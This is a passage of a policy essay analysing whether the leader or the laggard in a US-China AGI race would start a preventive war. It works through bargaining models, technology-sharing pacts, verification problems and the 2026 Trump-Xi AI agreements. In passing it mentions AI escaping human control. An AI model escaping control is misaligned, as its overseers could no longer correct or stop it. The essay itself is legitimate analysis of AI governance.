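| Warning time | Depends on seeing inside the leader's companies | About as long as the lag, unless the laggard steals a model |
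| Strength | Behind in AI | Ahead in AI, with AGI to help plan the attack |
| Who might retaliate | A nuclear-armed rival that is ahead in AI | A nuclear-armed rival that is behind in AI |
| Delay needed | Long enough to catch up | Long enough to make the lead secure |

Most of these differences favour an attack by the leader, which may explain the ranking. Some of them are weaker than they look.

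### Knowledge and warning

A laggard would have to risk war over a technology nobody had built yet, whereas a monopolist could test its AGI and see what it did for research and weapons. That should make a deliberate attack by the laggard less likely, but uncertainty can also cause attacks. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge what their rivals can do. Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period.

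A monopolist would also be uncertain, because it would know what its own AGI could do but not how close the laggard was. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in that collection, expect the great powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They think any country that did get ahead would be too unsure how big its lead was, or how long it would last, to try anything dramatic. If the gap between the first and second AGI were only a few weeks, the leader would have little time to plan an attack or use what it gained.

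### Strength and retaliation

The two-round example in the theory of preventive war somewhat supports the RAND ranking, because the declining leader was harder to placate with concessions than the declining laggard.

A country that alone had AGI might also be able to fight cheaply, for instance by disabling its rival's networks at the start. This makes an attack by the leader more tempting, but it makes an attack by the laggard more tempting too. Suppose fighting now would cost the declining side a in every round, and fighting later would cost the rising side b. To avoid a later war, the rising side would concede up to b. Very patient states therefore fight if the shift in the odds exceeds

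a + b.

Suppose a country that alone has AGI would lose 0.03 by fighting a war, and any other country would lose 0.15. A leader protecting its monopoly would lose 0.03 by fighting now, and the laggard would lose 0.15 by fighting later, so the leader attacks if the shift is larger than the sum, 0.18. The threshold is the same for a laggard trying to prevent a monopoly, because it would lose 0.15 by fighting now and the leader would lose 0.03 by fighting later. The laggard has reason to act early because it knows that a leader with AGI would lose little in a war and so would concede little to avoid one.

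Both results change if the laggard's nuclear weapons would survive, as Fearon expects. The leader's losses from war would then be far greater than 0.03, and if a + b were 1 or more, no shift would be large enough to justify war. The leader might still try a limited attack, hoping the laggard would not respond with nuclear weapons.

### How much delay an attack would buy

If ability doubles every 3.6 months, a leader that is six months ahead has about 3.2 times the laggard's ability. The laggard would catch up if it delayed the leader by six months. If the leader instead delayed the laggard by the same amount, its advantage would grow to a factor of about 10. Either attack changes the ratio by the same factor, so the value of a delay does not by itself explain why the leader would be more likely to attack.

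Keeping the advantage is harder for both sides. If the laggard attacked, the leader could soon pull ahead again after rebuilding, because it has many more chips. To keep a monopoly, the leader would have to keep attacking, and bombing data centres would not erase a stolen model that the laggard had stored elsewhere. But the leader would have fewer targets than the laggard if the Modern War Institute is right that China has about a tenth as many data centres as the United States.

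The RAND ranking is a judgement about situations that have never occurred, and the nearest precedents went the other way. The United States did not attack to keep its atomic monopoly, while Japan attacked as a laggard. The ranking is more useful as a reason to worry about both the leader and the laggard than as a forecast of which would attack.

### What governments believe

Mueller argues that the speed of progress matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. Chinese leaders might, for example, accept that an American company was about to build AGI but doubt that Washington could control the company well enough to use the AGI.

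*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects many policymakers to dismiss AGI as science fiction, because they have no experience of it and little concrete evidence about it. This makes preventive war less likely, but also leaves governments less prepared for an AI that escapes control. The indifference may not last. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, though this doesn't show that either government believes AI will decide who dominates the world.

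Scepticism about AGI protects the leader more than the laggard. Before AGI exists, a sceptical laggard will not attack to prevent it. Once the leader has a working AGI, its own government can no longer dismiss the technology and may be the only one that fully understands what it stands to lose. This is another reason a monopolist could be the more dangerous side.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials who see the same facts could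 apparently give opposite advice because they define AGI differently. However, an aggressive response need not be an attack, and people in an exercise risk nothing.

Clark thinks people who advise governments face an awkward choice, because officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but understanding it better may make them more likely to consider an attack. Mueller advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He concedes that the American government has little influence over how AGI is described compared with the companies, which attract investment by predicting enormous changes.

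### Shifts that a rival cannot see

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a state that can choose to become more powerful and a rival that may not notice. If the rival can see everything, peace should hold, because the state won't start a dangerous weapons programme that would provoke an attack before it was finished. If the programme can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro used the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly about weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

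Suppose an attack would set the attacker back 10 units but spare it a loss of 40 if the other state has a secret programme. The attacker does better to strike if it thinks the chance of a programme is above 25%. Say its estimate starts at 60%, and its spies then find nothing. If the spies would detect a real programme only half the time, the estimate falls to 43%, and the attacker still strikes. If they would detect one 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 13% and the attacker holds back, so better intelligence protects a state that has no programme.

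If the attacker would lose only 4 by attacking, instead of 10, an attack is worth making when the chance of a programme is as low as 10%. States that expect to be watched and attacked will start fewer programmes, until the chance settles at about 10%, where attacking is no better or worse than holding back. An attack then hits a state with no programme nine times out of ten, compared with three times out of four when the attacker would lose 10. This is why Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming.

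Almost every large AI developer is openly trying to build better models, so a rival knows that a programme exists but can't see how far it has got. By late 2026 American companies were keeping some of their strongest models to themselves, which weakens Vaynman and Volpe's expectation that breakthroughs would be fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to advertise them. A laggard cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is serving customers or running automated researchers. A monopolist, in turn, could not be sure that the laggard hadn't secretly stolen its model. Cheap, deniable cyberattacks would make mistakes more likely on both sides.

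### When both sides expect to decline

Washington and Beijing could each believe that it is the declining side, Washington because it fears that China will copy American AI, and Beijing because it fears that American AI will improve itself.

Suppose Washington is the leader and has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and war destroys a tenth of the benefits. Washington expects copying to reduce its chance to 45%, and Beijing expects self-improvement to raise Washington's chance to 75%. Both governments are very patient.

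| | Washington's calculation | Beijing's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Own chance of winning now | 60% | 40% |
| Own chance of winning later | 45% | 25% |
| What it gets per round by fighting now | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Most it can expect per round in peace, after the shift | 0.505 | 0.325 |

Each government expects to lose 15 percentage points, more than the threshold of about 11, so each would rather fight now. At least one must be wrong, because the leader's chance cannot both fall and rise. But comparing evidence might not help. If Washington convinced Beijing that copying was closing the gap, Beijing could relax, but Washington would have confirmed its own fear. Evidence that the lead was compounding would reassure Washington and alarm Beijing.

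Both fears can also be correct at different times. In the earlier example of a six-month head start with fast copying, the gap grew at first and then shrank. A laggard that expected this path would be most tempted to attack near the beginning, before the leader pulled away. The leader would be most tempted about six months later, when its advantage was greatest and about to shrink. A laggard that knew the gap would soon close should be willing to wait, unless it feared what the leader might do while its advantage was greatest.

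Either side can add to the other's fear by trying to prevent its own decline. Export controls slow copying, but they also give the laggard more reason to think it will fall behind for good. Espionage helps the laggard keep up and gives the leader evidence that its lead is shrinking.

### Averting an attack without knowing the trajectory

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three approaches, which he calls "protect and preempt," "threaten and respond," and "reassure and reward." He applies them to both countries, and most of them would work against a leader or a laggard.

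Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A country can hide or harden its facilities, intercept attacks, and spread its computing over many sites so that no single loss is crippling. The country has to pay most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Mueller also counts striking the rival's offensive weapons first as protection, but that is itself a preventive attack and could start the war it was meant to avoid.

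Threats of retaliation may be cheaper, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. These threats work best against large, open attacks. A government may doubt that its rival would risk a major war over minor sabotage, and a threat may not deter it at all if it expects to remain anonymous. Announcing exactly which acts will bring retaliation makes a threat more credible but also shows an attacker how far it can safely go.

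Rewards and reassurance make peace more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint development of AI, more openness, and leaving one's data centres vulnerable to attack to show good intentions. He warns that reputations change slowly, and that a rival will notice whatever confirms its suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue only while both sides behave well.

These approaches can conflict. A country can't protect its data centres fully and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may reduce suspicion while making the rival more capable. Mueller recommends starting with measures that have few such conflicts. Spare capacity threatens nobody, and the ability to identify an attacker makes retaliation more credible without adding offensive weapons.

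Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection, an idea they took from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as its rivals produced them. The strategy is meant to prevent a disaster however the race goes, and to leave later governments with as many options as possible.

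Such precautions would also be useful in a war unrelated to AI. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

The leader can make its AI more resilient without forecasting its lead, but doing so would still remove one of the laggard's ways of stopping a lead that compounds. Countermeasures could have a similar effect if they also weakened China's ability to retaliate. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a monopolist is more likely to attack, whether the laggard's data centres could survive an attack matters at least as much as whether the leader's could. An American strategy to protect American AI would not protect China's data centres. China could spread out its own computing, but it has so few chips that the lost efficiency would be harder to bear.

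## What the leader and the laggard could promise each other

Protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not remove the reason to attack. A bargain could remove it if each side believed the other's promises. The promises in doubt are those of the side gaining strength, which is the laggard if the lead is shrinking and the leader if it is growing. Generous payments at the start, as in the two-round example, do not bind that side later.

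### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A bargain that enforced itself would not depend on trust. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, looked for one in a model of two states racing towards transformative AI, a breakthrough so important that reaching it ends the race. Each state has a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader starts with more. Every round has four steps:

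1. Each state decides whether to pay for research, which has a fixed chance of producing one discovery.
2. A state that does research may also cause an accident, which harms both.
3. Any discovery that goes beyond what the leader already knew may turn out to be transformative AI. If it does, the winner collects a benefit in every later round and the loser pays a cost.
4. If the race is still on, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

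Under the pact, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to finish first. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is trying things for the first time.

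Each side keeps the pact because the other can punish a breach. The laggard can punish the leader by racing again, and the technology it has received keeps it close enough for this to worry the leader.

Payments work less well than sharing. A laggard that receives a lump sum can carry on racing. If the leader makes regular payments, the gap grows, and the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to bother racing. The laggard can foresee this and would rejoin the race just before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, so the two may never reach a deal. Stafford and Trager found that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off, payments fail even though sharing works.

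### How large the gap can be

The further behind the laggard is, the more willing it is to sign the pact, because it has less chance of winning. The leader is more willing to sign when the laggard is close. In one worked example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader that is three or more ahead would rather not share, so the pact holds only at a gap of two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

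A deal to share depends on high stakes. When the loser's cost was reduced from 4 to 1 per round, no deal worked at any gap between the two sides, because the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything.

A wide gap doesn't always lead to a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without a pact. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is, to stop the laggard from experimenting. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a very hostile laggard is most dangerous when it is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners on safety. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, which gives the leader another reason to share.

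### When the leader is also faster

The model assumes that both states have the same chance of making a discovery whenever they do research, so being ahead never makes the leader faster. That assumption fails if the lead compounds. The table uses the numbers from the worked example to show the laggard's chance of reaching transformative AI first if the race resumed.

| Discoveries behind | Does the pact hold at equal speed? | Laggard's chance at equal speed | Laggard's chance if the leader makes discoveries 1.5 times as often |
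|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no leader to share | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | No, the laggard would rather race | 35% | 6% |
| 2 | Yes | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | No, the leader would rather not share | 17% | 1% |

When both sides research at the same speed, a leader with a 24% chance of losing will share, but one with a 17% chance will not. Against the faster leader, a laggard would have only a 16% chance of winning even if it had drawn level. The comparison is rough because the leader also cares about accidents and the income it gives up by sharing. Still, a modest advantage in research speed could be enough to remove the threat that keeps the leader in the pact, even if the gap stayed at two discoveries.

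If both sides expect the leader to automate its research in two years, the laggard has a reason to race now, while it can still threaten the leader.

The leader could also share its automated researchers, keeping only the latest version for itself. But the laggard would need chips to run them, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Stafford and Trager count refraining from export controls as a form of sharing, so current American policy is close to the opposite of their pact.

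When a lead is eroding, the leader may have too little to offer. In one practical version of the pact, the leader would hand over all its research up to a certain date. If that date were a year in the past, China would probably gain little, since its best models are only months behind. A laggard that can copy the technology has no need to give up research in return for it. The pact works best when the lead is steady and the leader's research does not leak.

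### The nuclear version

The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries are not using it to make bombs. In 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the outline of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected that it gave them nothing in return for not building the bomb. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of them could build one within ten years. The final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

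Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, because these countries were close enough to building a bomb that a deal was worth offering them, but far enough away that they would accept it. They acknowledge that Swango, a historian of the treaty, denies that the United States intended such a trade. Some studies also find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons.

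The treaty required less of its laggards than an AI pact would require of China. Many of them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The leaders already had their bombs, so everyone knew roughly what it was like to live alongside a nuclear power. A laggard that signed an AI pact would help its rival reach a position that no country has held. In the model, the loser then suffers a fixed loss, but a real leader could decide how to treat its rival.

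### Why a rising leader's promise is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They find that a believable promise is difficult to make in the hardest case, where rivals are sure that the United States will gain such an advantage.

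One difficulty is that penalties which seem heavy today, such as a large fine or a ruined reputation, may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and powerful. Patell and Guest, like Delaney, doubt that international pressure would still work, because a dominant country might no longer need anyone's cooperation. American voters also might not punish their government for breaking its word to a foreign rival if doing so seemed to benefit them.

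Intentions can also change. A new government may not share the aims of the one that made the promise, and the same officials may change their minds once domination is within reach. Most theories of how states signal their intentions assume those intentions stay fixed.

The last difficulty is that an aggressive leader would make the same concessions as a restrained one. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 in advance to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 110, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance of dominating. No concession, however large, can therefore show the laggard that the leader is restrained.

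A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise is more useful. A restrained leader loses nothing under it, and if the penalty is at least 100, an aggressive leader does no better by breaking its word. But the penalty has to stay that large, and stay enforceable, after the leader has become dominant.

The laggard can learn more from a promise when the leader expects its lead to shrink. An aggressive leader that thinks its rival will catch up may dread leaving its advantage unused. In a variant of the model, Patell and Guest show that if it dreads this more than a war now, and the penalty for betrayal is high enough (110 in this example), it will refuse to promise, even though the laggard would respond by going to war. A leader that does promise therefore shows that it is restrained.

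### When a weaker promise is enough

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, because rivals are unlikely to be sure that the worst will happen. A laggard may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it for trampling.

Suppose the laggard gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The overall chance of trampling is then 12.5%. If trampling would cost the laggard 100 and a preventive war would cost it 10, it does better to attack when that chance is above 10%. To prevent the attack, the leader would only have to lower the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader would use its advantage from 50% to below 40%.

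This kind of reassurance becomes harder as AI advances. If the laggard were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the leader would have to bring the last estimate below 10%.

If the lead is temporary, the leader also only has to keep its promise until the laggard catches up or finds some other source of strength. If there is a 5% chance each year that the leader abandons its promise, the chance that it does so is 14% within three years and 79% within thirty. A laggard facing a compounding lead would need the leader to keep its promise indefinitely.

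Patell and Guest are right that a temporary lead shortens the time a promise must hold, but the leader may be most tempted to break the promise at the end of that time.

### Bargaining over growth itself

The two sides could also prevent the shift in power. Fearon suggested that a rising state could limit its own growth to avoid being attacked, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, worked out when this succeeds. In the model, two states divide a territory and also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war. If they can divide those resources freely, they never fight, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. A state that gives up resources today cannot make such large demands tomorrow, so its rival doesn't have to trust it.

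In the two-round example, very patient states fight if the odds shift by more than 0.11. A leader that could raise its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.9 might therefore stop at 0.8. It would still be stronger than before, and the laggard would have no reason to attack.

States have made bargains like this. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it agreed to limits and destroyed ships it had already built or started. In 1951, France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority. Germany could still grow, but France would have early warning if Germany began to rearm.

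Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a state can agree to limit. AI is harder to limit by agreement.

A country can't give up knowledge the way it can scrap a battleship. Chadefaux replies that knowledge matters mostly in combination with material resources, so a state can compensate by giving up more of those resources. For AI, these would be chips. If power depended equally on chips and software, and the leader's software doubled in quality every six months, the leader would have to give up half its chips every six months to keep its power constant, leaving it with a quarter of them after a year.

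Some capabilities, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, also arrive all at once. Chadefaux points out that a rising state may then have to concede either too little to satisfy its rival or so much that it becomes vulnerable itself. If automating AI research caused a similar jump in power, the two sides might have no safe compromise to agree on.

The growth that alarms a rival may also be what the rising state values most. Chadefaux doubts that China would reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. An American government would be just as reluctant to give up new medicines and higher incomes. In Chadefaux's model, when growth brings both wealth and power, war becomes possible again if the declining side cares more about the future than the rising side does. He suggests that autocracies are probably more patient than democracies, so the most dangerous pair would be a declining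 autocracy and a rising democracy. China and the United States would be such a pair if the American lead kept growing. But this is a conjecture, because nobody can measure a government's patience directly.

### Whether anyone could check the pace

Inspectors could count chips and data centres, as their predecessors counted battleships, but not better algorithms. Measuring the pace of progress directly would also be hard. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's main estimate of the company's speed-up had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. If a treaty had limited progress to twice the old pace, METR could not have told whether Anthropic was complying.

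According to Patell and Guest, a laggard would have to verify that the AI systems it could see were within the agreed limits and that there were no powerful systems it could not see. To rule out secret systems, it might have to track large amounts of computing throughout the United States. Its inspectors might also learn how the leader's best models worked and take that knowledge home. The Baruch Plan failed partly over who would take the first irreversible step. The leader would face a similar problem, because it would risk losing its secrets before it knew whether the laggard would keep its side of the deal.

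Stafford and Trager are more optimistic, arguing that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that a rival would probably notice. They also tested a version of their pact in which the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The pact sometimes still held, because the laggard preferred free technology to the cost and risk of secret work. This was most likely when transformative AI was many rounds away or when accidents were common or severe. A pact may therefore need less checking early in a race than near the end, when a single hidden project could decide the result.

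### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The actual talks between the United States and China have been much less ambitious. Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence" (President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

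Both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous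 for major military actions".

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

None of these reported commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or what a dominant country could do to the other. The incident channel could still prevent an accidental war. If a government saw a strange attack on its networks, it could ask its rival about it before retaliating, and the rival would have good reason to answer if the attack was an accident.

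The promise to leave people in charge of military decisions should be fairly easy to keep, because both governments have their own reasons to want this. But for the same reason, neither can learn much from it about the other's intentions, and a human commander could still order a preventive attack.

Patell and Guest regard private assurances as weak evidence because a side gives up nothing by making them. But they think regular meetings can show whether a rival's intentions are changing and give the two sides a place to negotiate stronger commitments later.

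### Which side expects to fall behind

The two governments have emphasised different dangers. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the September summit Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs. BigGo Finance reported that Washington also tightened its chip export limits shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Each of these positions makes sense whether one expects the American lead to shrink or grow.

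| Position | If the government expects the lead to erode | If it expects the lead to compound |
|---|---|---|
| Xi calls for human control | China wants calm while it catches up | China wants to slow a leader it can't match |
| Trump resists curbs | The United States fears that limits would help China catch up | The United States sees no need to bargain away a growing advantage |
| Washington tightens chip exports | The United States is slowing a rising rival | The United States is making its advantage harder to reverse |

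The positions may also have nothing to do with the lead. Xi may worry about losing control of AI, and Trump may oppose regulation for domestic reasons.

Some evidence suggests that China wants time. After an earlier summit in May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing was trying to extend the trade truce and delay new tariffs and export controls. A side that expects to grow stronger, as American planners did in 1941, benefits from delay, so this would fit with China expecting to catch up. But the CSIS analysis was mainly about trade and Taiwan, and a country that feared falling further behind might also seek delay if it had no better option.

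An offer that required a concession would be more revealing. If Beijing offered to open its data centres to inspectors in return for limits on automated research in the United States, that would suggest it feared the American lead would compound. If Washington offered China advanced chips in return for limits on Chinese AI, that would suggest it expected China to catch up. The reported results of the September and November meetings included neither offer.
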